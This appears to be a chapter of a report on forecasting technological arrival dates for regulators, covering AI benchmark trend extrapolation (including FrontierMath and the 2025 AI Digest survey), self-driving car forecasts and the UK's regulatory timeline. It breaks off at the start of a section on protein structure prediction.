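Only the side of the forecast range that failed the test needs widening. For a capability that depends on new physical equipment, the record on hydrogen and carbon capture suggests that the slow side may need it more. The factor of 1.6 is rough, because thirty questions about AI in one year share many causes and a single unexpected model could account for most of the misses. Errors generally grow with the length of the forecast, so for a capability eight years away, 1.6 is more likely to be too small than too large.

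## Extending benchmark trends

In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Applying such a rule to AI takes only a few past scores. The forecaster picks a benchmark that represents the capability, measures how fast the best score has been rising, and calculates when it would reach the pass mark at that pace. The calculation differs between quantities that can grow without limit and scores that stop at 100%.

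### The two formulas

If an unbounded quantity doubles every *d* months, then

wait = *d* × log₂(target / current).

The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the current level. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a centre with ten times the capacity of the current record is 3.3 doublings away, or about 23 months. Raising the target to twenty times adds only seven months. The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time, because an error there is repeated with every doubling. If the true figure is nine months, the wait for ten times the capacity is 30 months.

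A percentage score can't keep doubling. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the best score tends to rise slowly while models can do only the easiest tasks, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest are left. The usual way to straighten this S-shaped curve is to replace each score *p* with its log-odds:

L(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Raising a score from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a task, from 1:49 to 1:24. Raising it from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles them, from 1:9 to 1:4. In log-odds these two steps are about the same size (0.71 and 0.81), while the step from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Todd attributes some of his slow forecasts to not having fully appreciated this, and says they improved once he had.

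If the best score took a time *T* to rise from *a* to *b*, the wait until it reaches *c* is

wait = *T* × (L(*c*) − L(*b*)) / (L(*b*) − L(*a*)).

The steps also stretch out near the top, where going from 96% to 98% is as large a step as going from 2% to 4%. A regulator who sets a pass mark of 98% instead of 94% may therefore wait months longer, or forever if 3% of the answers in the key are wrong.

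### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

When FrontierMath came out in late 2024, the best score was 2%. Within a month, OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%. The record was 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

To predict at the end of 2025 when a model would reach 94%, a forecaster had to choose a starting score. The table treats each starting score as if it were from the end of 2024.

| Starting score | Log-odds gained during 2025 | Still needed to reach 94% | Forecast |
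|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 3.52 | 3.13 | November 2026 |
| 18.7%, o3 as tested by Epoch AI | 1.09 | 3.13 | November 2028 |
| 24%, o3 as tested by OpenAI | 0.78 | 3.13 | January 2030 |

Starting the trend at 2% counts the jump from o3 as normal progress, while starting at 24% treats it as a one-off. This choice moves the predicted date by about three years. In August 2025 Todd forecast 97% for 2030, almost exactly what the slowest line gives. The actual date was two months before the earliest forecast in the table.

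The middle and last rows differ only in who ran the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used a stronger set-up or more computing power. OpenAI also tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. In November 2025, Epoch AI began letting models use ten times as much text per problem. It had found that GPT-5 scored 29% with the larger allowance, up from 25%.

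The 94% and the 40.7% also come from different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI published a new version in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. The ranking of models stayed similar, but scores rose for all models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 of the 300 problems in the main set as corrected and five as removed. If no model could ever get a flawed problem right, a perfect model would have scored only 57% on the old version, and the 40.7% score would have been 71% of the maximum.

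With all the old scores rescaled this way, the fastest line reaches 94% in June 2026 and the slowest in July 2027. The gap shrinks from three years to about one, and the true date falls inside it. The real ceiling was probably somewhat above 57%, since models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, and some of those were presumably flawed. Nobody could have made this correction at the time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) treated a 10% error rate as a cautious assumption.

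That article also repeats a projection from Epoch AI's report on AI in 2030 that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro then set a record of 50% on the old version, and in June Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new one. If a rule had named "FrontierMath" without a version number, lawyers could have disputed whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Borrowing a longer record

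FrontierMath was about a year old at the end of 2025, so its history was too short to show how often jumps like o3's occur. A forecaster can instead extend the trend in a general measure of ability that has a longer history, then convert the result into a score on the new test.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared this two-step method with fitting an S-curve directly to release dates. One of its general measures was the rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Another was the single number that best accounts for the differences between models' scores on a set of benchmarks. Both rose in nearly a straight line with release date.

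They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated. For record-setting models, the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 12.5 percentage points for the direct method, 9.5 for the method using Chatbot Arena ratings, and 8.2 for the method using the combined benchmark number. Few models set records, so the differences between methods are uncertain. Chatbot Arena ratings have no ceiling, but they only rank models against the others on the site at the time.

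*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea more widely by combining many benchmarks into one capability scale. Extending the trend gives a gain of 1.8 units in the three years to October 2028, twice the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The paper converts that gain into a time horizon (the length of task that AI can handle) of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of the interval is more than 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, the date of reaching a given horizon would be uncertain by about 14 months.

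Forecasters can also predict scores from the computing power that developers use for training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. They used older models to estimate the score that only a small share of models should exceed at each amount of training compute, then checked this boundary on newer models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models within the boundary was less than two percentage points from the intended share. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising because newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same compute. A forecast from compute alone would have predicted that models would reach those scores later than they did.

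Compute is also the figure that companies are least willing to publish. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected records for 62 AI systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had one. So unless the law makes companies disclose compute, this method works best for the models of least concern to a regulator of the most advanced AI. Predicting a date would also require a separate forecast of when somebody will use that much compute.

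### The 2025 survey, one year on

Binksmith and colleagues' survey for the website AI Digest is the fullest check of one-year AI benchmark forecasts. Most participants came through AI Digest's X posts and newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They therefore expected much faster progress than the published researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed did.

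The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the predictions for January 2026 from Pimpale and colleagues' formula, which used the Chatbot Arena rating.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, seven machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
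| Cybench, security tasks | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | | 40.7% |

The crowd and the formula made nearly the same errors on the two benchmarks that both forecast as percentages. Both forecasts were six or seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench. The formula did much worse on RE-Bench, where Pimpale and colleagues had results only from models whose testers had not tuned the surrounding software for the best performance. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because the forecasts did not account for the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

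The near-perfect figure for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the sizes of the two groups as 138 and 275. These errors partly cancelled when the organisers took the median of all the responses.

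Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had called the test hard without extending its trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, the optimists argued that companies work hard to do well on the test and that scores climb fast on the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were right and finds it puzzling that the score stopped at 80.9%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

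Participants could also give an 80% interval. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, with an average of 81%. This coverage is far better than that of the Hypermind forecasts of 2021. However, all 684 intervals concern the same five outcomes, so they are weaker evidence of calibration than their number suggests.

The forecasts were worse on questions about effects outside the laboratory. Only 58% of the intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the true figure, which was nearly double the median forecast. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk from Medium to High, and it did. Many had reasoned that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, but a model that could help someone with basic training make a known one also met OpenAI's definition of High.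 An event with a 30% chance is not very surprising by itself, but Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biologists in a separate study had also badly underestimated this kind of help. Participants overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

### When the slope changes

Extending a trend line means assuming that progress will continue at its past pace. In early 2025, forecasters could see that AI capabilities had been improving faster since 2024, but they could not tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one.

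Averaging two trends can hide the risk that a capability arrives before the rule meant to govern it. Suppose a quantity doubled every eight months for years but has recently doubled every four, and the target is 16 times the current level. The target is four doublings away, which takes 32 months on the old trend and 16 on the new. An average doubling time of six months gives 24 months, so an official who needs 20 months to bring in a rule would seem to have enough time. But if the two trends are equally likely to hold, there is a 50% chance that the rule comes too late. As with experts who disagree, it is better to average the probabilities of arrival by a given date than to average the predicted dates.

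If a trend has steepened, each new record beats the last by more than the old line predicted for the time between them. A single jump can also leave every later score above the line, even after progress returns to its earlier pace. Records come only a few times a year, so a forecaster may need most of a year to tell a jump from a steeper slope. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring several indicators frequently, to catch breaks in a trend as well as to extend it. The most obvious cause of a further change is that AI systems now contribute to AI research, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions as a reason its forecast for 2028 could be wrong.

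### When the test runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't measure further progress. The remaining differences between their scores come mostly from chance and mistakes in the answer key. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. FrontierMath fits this pattern, including its hardest section, which has several dozen problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on that section.

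The replacement benchmark is too new to have a trend to extend. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and four other AI systems scored 0%. Going from 3% to 98% is a gain of 7.4 in log-odds, which would take about two years at the pace that took FrontierMath scores from 2% to 40.7%. Nobody yet knows whether scores on the new benchmark will rise at that pace.

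A forecaster can sometimes apply the old slope to the new test by comparing models that have taken both. Costa did this with six models on MMLU and its harder replacement, MMLU-Pro. On the log-odds scale, a one-unit gain on MMLU corresponded to a 0.98-unit gain on MMLU-Pro, so the slope hardly changed. On raw percentages the ratio was 1.31, which is another reason to use log-odds. But with only six models, the log-odds ratio could plausibly lie between 0.79 and 1.16. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 23 models. A regulator whose rule depends on a benchmark could require the testing body to run both the old and new versions on that many models before switching.

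### When developers train for the test

Scores can also rise because developers train models specifically for the benchmark, or because its questions have leaked into the training data. Scores on the benchmark then improve faster than scores on similar problems the developer has never seen.

Epoch AI can check whether OpenAI trained on the answers to FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has all 290 private problems in the main set, but Epoch AI has withheld the solutions to 53 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and 42% of the rest. In the hardest section, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and 55% of the rest. Neither gap is statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. But a ten-point gap on 53 problems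 is only about five problems, so the check could miss moderate training on the answers. Withholding more solutions would help, as would using problems the developer has never seen.

Companies can work on raising a test score even without leaked answers. Anthropic often put SWE-bench first when it announced a model, and some engineers' job was to raise the score. Forecasters should therefore expect the score to keep rising quickly, but be more cautious about concluding that models have improved as much at ordinary programming.

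### From a score to real work

FrontierMath problems require a final answer, usually a number or a formula, that a program can check, whereas mathematicians have to write proofs that other people can follow. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours each on ten problems with known solutions of up to 12 pages. Thirty experts marked the results. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the problems, but only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, solved nine, but the reviewers gave a third of its answers negative average scores, and First Proof describes the writing as generally weak.

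In 2026 the same model scored 98% on one mathematics test, 70% on another and 3% on a third. Extending the trend on each test would give a different arrival date for "AI that can do research mathematics". As Terence Tao said in a lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, "Successes are announced and failures are not," so reports of solved open problems can't replace the tests.

Weak writing hasn't kept mathematicians from using AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use. Even so, the lag between high scores and wide use was short in this field, where trying a model costs little and nobody needs a licence to use one.

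AI use has also exceeded forecasts. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. This and the revenue figures are reasons not to add a standard delay to a date projected from benchmark trends.

### How far ahead the method has held

The best benchmark forecasts made about a year ahead have been off by roughly ten percentage points. The 2025 survey's medians missed the four percentage scores by an average of 10 points, and Pimpale and colleagues' formula missed its two by 11. A single jump in scores can still cause a much larger miss, as happened with the 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark.

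The time a score takes to rise by ten points depends on the pace and on where the pass mark lies. The table gives this time at the fastest and slowest paces from the FrontierMath example.

| Ten-point rise | At the faster pace | At the slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 1.4 months | 6 months |
| 85% to 95% | 4 months | 19 months |

A regulator who can choose a benchmark's pass mark will get a more precise predicted date by setting it near the middle of the scale than near the top. However, reaching a middle mark may be weaker evidence that the system is ready for real use.

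Few forecasts that extend benchmark trends more than a year ahead have been tested, and their record is poor. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, but the best score passed 32% before the end of 2025. The three-year forecast in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* won't come due until October 2028.

If a benchmark lasts only two years, a regulator with a three-year lead time can't extend its trend far enough. For forecasts that long, it makes more sense to extend an index that adds new tests as old ones saturate, or a quantity with no ceiling. In both cases, an error in the estimated pace throws the forecast off by more each year. An official at the end of 2025 who gave equal weight to the fastest and slowest FrontierMath trend lines would have put the chance of a 94% score within three years at 50%, but models reached that score in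 about nine months.

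## Self-driving cars

Most forecasts of benchmark scores have underestimated the pace of progress, whereas forecasts of self-driving cars overestimated it. From 2012 onwards, carmakers, software firms and ministers predicted that self-driving cars would arrive around 2020, but by then nearly every car on the road still had a human driver. The exceptions included Waymo's taxis in Phoenix, which in October 2020 began carrying the general public with no one in the driver's seat. How wrong a forecast was therefore depends on the kind of driving it covered.

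### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels:

- Level 0: the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings.
- Level 1: the car either steers or controls its speed.
- Level 2: the car does both, and the human watches the road the whole time.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in some conditions, such as a single motorway lane, and the human must take over when it asks.
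- Level 4: the car never needs a human to take over, but it drives itself only within limits, such as one part of a city.
- Level 5: the car can drive anywhere a human can.

Only cars at Level 4 or above can drive with the driver's seat empty. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. In London, the licensed driver in an Uber and Wayve car stays legally responsible for the whole journey, so the law treats the car much like a Level 2 car, regardless of what the software could do alone. The Greater London Authority notes that the UK's transport department no longer uses the levels. The department instead considers whether a car has a "user-in-charge", the Law Commission's term for someone who may have to take the controls but isn't legally responsible for the driving while the car drives itself.

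Level 4 includes both a service limited to one suburb and one that covers most of a country. Two forecasters can give dates many years apart for the arrival of Level 4 because they have different services in mind.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Each delay in the table runs from the end of the promised period. If a forecast hasn't come true, the delay is a minimum, counted to early December 2026 (October 2024 for Tesla).

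| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2012 | Driverless cars on the market by 2018 | Waymo, its successor, opened driverless taxis to the public in October 2020 | 1.8 years |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Fully autonomous cars on sale by 2020, able to handle city traffic | Not yet | At least 5.9 years |
| Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary, September 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world within ten years | Not yet; Europe has no driverless service | At least 1.2 years |
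| Foxx, 2016 | Fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021 | Not yet | At least 4.9 years |
| Ford, August 2016 | Fully self-driving vehicles by 2021 | Not yet | At least 4.9 years |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Not yet | At least 5.2 years |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car by 2020 | On the market in March 2021 | About 3 months |
| UK government, November 2017 | Cars without a human operator on the roads by 2021 | Not yet | At least 4.9 years |
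| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | In October 2024 Tesla still promised its first driverless paid rides for 2025 | At least 3.8 years |

Gizmodo Australia checked the Lyft and Honda forecasts, among others, in 2021, and Foxx's 2016 forecast comes second-hand from *Where’s My Self-Driving Car?* (2021).

Only two of the nine forecasts have come true, with an average delay of one year. Even if the other seven came true tomorrow, the median delay of all nine would be 4.9 years, so an official who looked only at those two would underestimate how late the industry runs. The British target was set 4.1 years ahead and is already 4.9 years late, an overrun of at least 120%, compared with a median of 40% for nuclear projects.

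These nine forecasts are not a random sample, because journalists and bloggers like to collect famous misses. Honda's forecast is also not directly comparable with the rest. Honda promised a car whose driver must stay ready to take over, which is much easier to build than a robotaxi, and it chose when the car would go on sale.

Some forecasters became more confident when they should have become less so. Foxx moved his date about four years closer between 2015 and 2016. Elon Musk said in September 2015 that fully autonomous Teslas would be ready by 2018, and each year from 2020 to 2023 he forecast full self-driving for that year. In December 2020 he gave Tesla a 100% chance of having Level 5 cars in 2021. It did not, so his forecast had a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. An official could have discounted the later forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success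 and one imaginary failure to the record. After four misses in a row, the rule gives the next forecast a one in six chance of being right.

By the early 2020s, some observers had become too pessimistic. In May 2022, The Truth About Cars' *U.S. Transportation Secretary Realizes Autonomous Cars Aren't Ready* (2022) quoted Pete Buttigieg, then Transportation Secretary, as saying that widespread autonomous driving had "been seven years away for 10 years". In March 2023, GlobalData analysts expected no meaningful deployment of fully self-driving vehicles until closer to 2035. Less than three years later, Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Adding a decade to every forecast because earlier ones had failed would have produced dates that were much too late.

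Gizmodo Australia also quotes a 2017 forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that holds up well. McKinsey expected Level 4 vehicles to appear within about five years, limited to particular places and uses, and warned that proving them safe might take years. Waymo's driverless service met that description in 2020. Foxx's forecast would also have come true, more than a year early, if he had said "in at least one American city" instead of "everywhere".

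### The British record

The UK is a useful case because its government forecast the same capability several times, and controlled some of the conditions for it.

| Date of statement | What the government expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Cars with no human operator by 2021 | None |
| August 2020 | Automated lane keeping in new cars from spring 2021 | None |
| April 2021 | The first self-driving cars, meaning lane keeping, possibly by the end of 2021 | None |
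| May 2024 | Self-driving vehicles on the roads by 2026 | Government changed the date in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Full legal regime in the second half of 2027 | Still open |
| June 2025 | Pilots with no safety driver from spring 2026 | Permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026, but no driverless passenger service by October |

The 2021 aim had critics from the start. The UK government's *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017) also predicted that the driverless car industry would be worth £28 billion and employ 27,000 people, and promised to rewrite the rules to attract companies. An article in The Conversation (2017) pointed out that there was no public evidence that the UK was ahead of its rivals. Philip Hammond, the finance minister, conceded before the Budget that some would call the move bold. Three months later, the London Assembly's transport committee forecast that driverless cars wouldn't be on the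 road until at least the 2030s, according to Local Transport Today's *Driverless cars won't be on the road until the 2030s* (2018). That was about a decade later than the government's aim. If driverless taxis reach London in 2027, they will arrive six years after the government's date and at least three years before the committee's.

In February 2021 the transport department announced that the country was on track, citing its work on a process to allow trials without a safety driver. That was progress on the rules, but it didn't show that any company had a car good enough to use them. Transport Network's *UK adrift on self-driving car targets* reports that by January 2022 the department had admitted to the trade magazine that no such trials had taken place. The department attributed this to the technology not being ready for British roads and weather, rather than to regulatory barriers.

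The department's explanation is probably right for driverless cars. Even in the US, Waymo was then carrying the public without drivers only in the Phoenix area, on roads quite unlike London's, and the department was offering to help companies that wanted to go further than its code of practice allowed. But the department has an interest in saying that its own rules weren't the problem, and the code at the time did require a driver or operator, inside or outside the car, who could take over.

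It is less convincing for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that drives the car in a single lane. Germany's transport authority approved a Mercedes system in December 2021, under an international regulation that the UK had also adopted. When the British deadline passed, the department had not published its response to a consultation on the Highway Code rules for such cars. So at least one carmaker had a product that met the international standard before Britain had finished its rules. The president of the AA, a motoring organisation, thought missing the target was no bad thing, and had argued that lane keeping should count as assisted driving.

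The next date came with the Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, when the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the responsible government unit, announced that self-driving vehicles were "set to be on roads by 2026". Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* reports that ministers were aiming for "as soon as 2026", which makes 2026 the earliest date rather than a deadline. A year later, a new government said the legislation would take effect in the second half of 2027.

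This time the companies said they were waiting for the law. Andrew Macdonald, a senior vice president at Uber, told the BBC that Uber was ready to launch robotaxis as soon as the regulations allowed it. BBC's *UK driverless cars coming in 2027* describes a ride across central London in a Wayve car whose safety driver never touched the controls. In Top Gear's *“Self-driving cars don't exist in the UK,” says university boffin* (2025), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, said that even the 2027 date sounded ambitious, because regulators need time to work out how to use a new law once they have it.

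One smooth ride is very weak evidence of readiness, and Uber had a strong incentive to press for an early opening. Still, in June 2025 the government brought forward small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026, a year earlier than planned. It formally met that date. Lightwood (2026) announced the regulations on 23 April in a ministerial statement, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, and they took effect on 15 May. If Uber and Wayve were ready in May 2025, the law had held them back for at least a year.

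Events since then make it harder to blame the law alone. Popa reported that by early September, almost four months after the permit route opened, no operator had completed even the route's first stage in London. Uber and Wayve instead launched under the older private hire rules, which require a driver. Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). In July, the trade body techUK (2026) forecast that self-driving passenger services would operate in the city this year, subject to Transport for London's approval.

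Four months may be too short to complete the process. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the guidance for applicants, came out only on 31 March. Applicants must show that a car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, that remote staff only advise it, and that the operator can handle breakdowns and cyberattacks. Transport for London must also consent to each passenger service. By October it had promised to publish guidance on how it would decide but had not said when.

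The 2021 date was therefore missed mostly because the technology wasn't ready, while the slip from 2026 to 2027 began as a legal delay. The two delays overlapped. Even if the whole Automated Vehicles Act had been in force in 2021, London would probably still have had no driverless taxis that year. A forecast for the UK needs to estimate both when a company can show that its cars are safe on British roads and when the law will let them run, because service can't start before the later of the two dates.

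### Driverless services in 2026

Waymo is the largest operator with published figures. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas in February 2026. Eight months earlier it was giving just over 250,000, so rides were doubling about once a year. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. By the end of October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that its cars have driven over 300 million miles autonomously.

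"Operating in a city" can mean several things. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo carried hundreds of thousands of passengers before 14 October, when it began letting anyone download the app and hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

The business still depends on outside money. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results within a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo said in February that the new money would help it expand to more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By late October it seemed to have added about nine, so even the company with the best record was behind schedule.

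Driverless taxis also run in China, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. In May 2025, Uber had partnerships with 18 self-driving firms and was providing tens of thousands of driverless trips a month worldwide through its app. But General Motors paused its Cruise service in San Francisco in 2023 over safety concerns.

The BBC reported that numerous studies based on American data suggest automated cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. The London Assembly Transport Committee is not persuaded that this will carry over to London's roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, questioned the operators' claims in his evidence to the committee. Witnesses described cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, and awkward encounters with emergency services.

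There is still little data on deaths involving self-driving cars. About 40,000 people a year die in American road crashes, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, which is one death for every 80 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 300 million miles would be expected to have between three and four deaths, and the chance of it having none would be e^(−3.75), or about 2%. A record of no deaths over that distance would therefore be good evidence that the fleet was safer than the average human driver. Over 20 million miles the chance of no deaths would be 78%, so the same record would be almost no evidence. The comparison is rough because self-driving taxis and ordinary cars use different roads. Injuries and minor collisions are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner.

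### Why the dates were too early

Any explanation has to account for both the missed dates and the driverless service that opened in Phoenix in 2020, within the period many forecasters had named.

The usual explanation for the delay is that a car that copes with ordinary traffic may still fail in rare situations, such as odd roadworks or a police officer waving it through a red light. *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* illustrates the difficulty with a football field on which each ten-yard stretch is twice as long as the one before, so the last is 5,120 yards long. A team that has crossed nine of the ten stretches has covered only about half the distance. Someone who saw "90% done" in 2016 and assumed each stretch took equally long would have expected the rest within months, but at a constant speed it would take as long as everything before. It would take less time if progress sped up. Benchmark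 scores near 100% pose the same problem, but taxis need a higher success rate than most benchmarks do. A score of 98% on a mathematics test is impressive, while a taxi that drives safely on 98% of trips is unusable.

The difficulty of handling rare situations would help explain why the Phoenix service was possible. A company that operates in one area avoids many of these situations, such as snow or a medieval street plan, and can learn to handle the rest by driving the same roads repeatedly. This difficulty would also explain slow growth at first, and Waymo took more than five years to expand from Phoenix to six metropolitan areas.

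The need to prove safety also explains why demonstrations misled people. The Phoenix service opened to the general public five years after Steve Mahan's ride through Austin. Forecasters in 2015 and 2016 had seen cars drive themselves, and many seem to have assumed that only refinements remained. But the evidence that would justify removing the driver comes from millions of miles of driving, which a company can't collect quickly. The need to prove safety may also help explain why driverless taxis came before privately owned driverless cars. An operator can keep its taxis within an area it has tested and recall them overnight, while a car sold to a customer may go anywhere. The British pilots also exclude private cars.

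Local mapping is often given as a reason too. Companies such as Waymo prepare a detailed map of the streets before their cars drive there alone, so service spreads city by city. This explains why forecasts of self-driving cars "everywhere", like Foxx's, failed, but not why Ford's did. In January 2017 Ford said its 2021 vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals and would work "in a predefined area", so its forecast already allowed for mapping.

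Commercial motives pushed forecast dates earlier. Companies wanted investors and engineers, and the British government wanted to attract the companies. But Google had similar motives in 2012, and its six-year forecast was off by less than two years. Business Insider didn't sell cars, but in 2016 it forecast 10 million self-driving cars for 2020, according to Gizmodo Australia. That figure included some that weren't fully autonomous. Outsiders probably took their dates from the companies, which would mean that agreement among forecasters added little evidence. Motives also can't explain why driverless taxis took so long to spread after 2020, since a firm eager for revenue would have expanded faster if it could. Cost may have contributed more to that delay, given the losses at Alphabet's Other Bets.

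Most of the difficulty therefore lies in handling rare situations and proving safety, and a service can do both in one city long before it can in most cities. Few of the forecasters gave separate dates for opening in one city and opening in most. The Insurance Information Institute, an American industry body, considered only general use. In February 2013 it estimated that truly autonomous vehicles would take 15 to 20 years to populate US roads, a range of 2028 to 2033 that could still turn out to be right.

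## Protein structure prediction

Accurate predictions of protein structure came earlier than one of the field's best-known commentators expected, unlike self-driving cars, which came later than their makers had promised. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, fairly easily, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and needs equipment worth millions of dollars. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued, on accepting a Nobel Prize, that the sequence should fully determine the shape, and researchers have since tried to compute the shape from the sequence.

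### The contest and its score

Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a public contest held every two years. Its organisers describe the 2020 round in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). They collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not made public, so nobody can train a system on the answers. They send out the sequences, and research groups have about three weeks to return predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

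The main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. As *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains, assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An atom is one or two ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 30% of amino acids are within 1 ångström, 55% within 2, 80% within 4 and 95% within 8, the prediction scores 65.

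The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who has competed in CASP, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020). Random predictions score about 20, predictions with the right general shape score about 50, and only predictions that also get the small details right score above 90. A score of 100 is very unlikely because laboratory measurements contain errors, so the organisers treat about 90 as comparable to experiment.

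Some protein structures are much easier to predict than others. If a laboratory has already found the shape of a related protein, predictors can use it as a template. The hardest proteins to predict have no detectable relative with a known shape.

### The scores from 2006 to 2020

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold and returned in 2020 with a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2. The figures below for the hardest targets come from the news site AIhub, and those for targets with templates come from CASP's summary of its progress. The descriptions of the early years on the hardest targets follow *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018).

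| Contest | Winner's score on the hardest targets | Targets with templates |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | Flat | Slow gains |
| 2014 | Barely higher | Slow gains |
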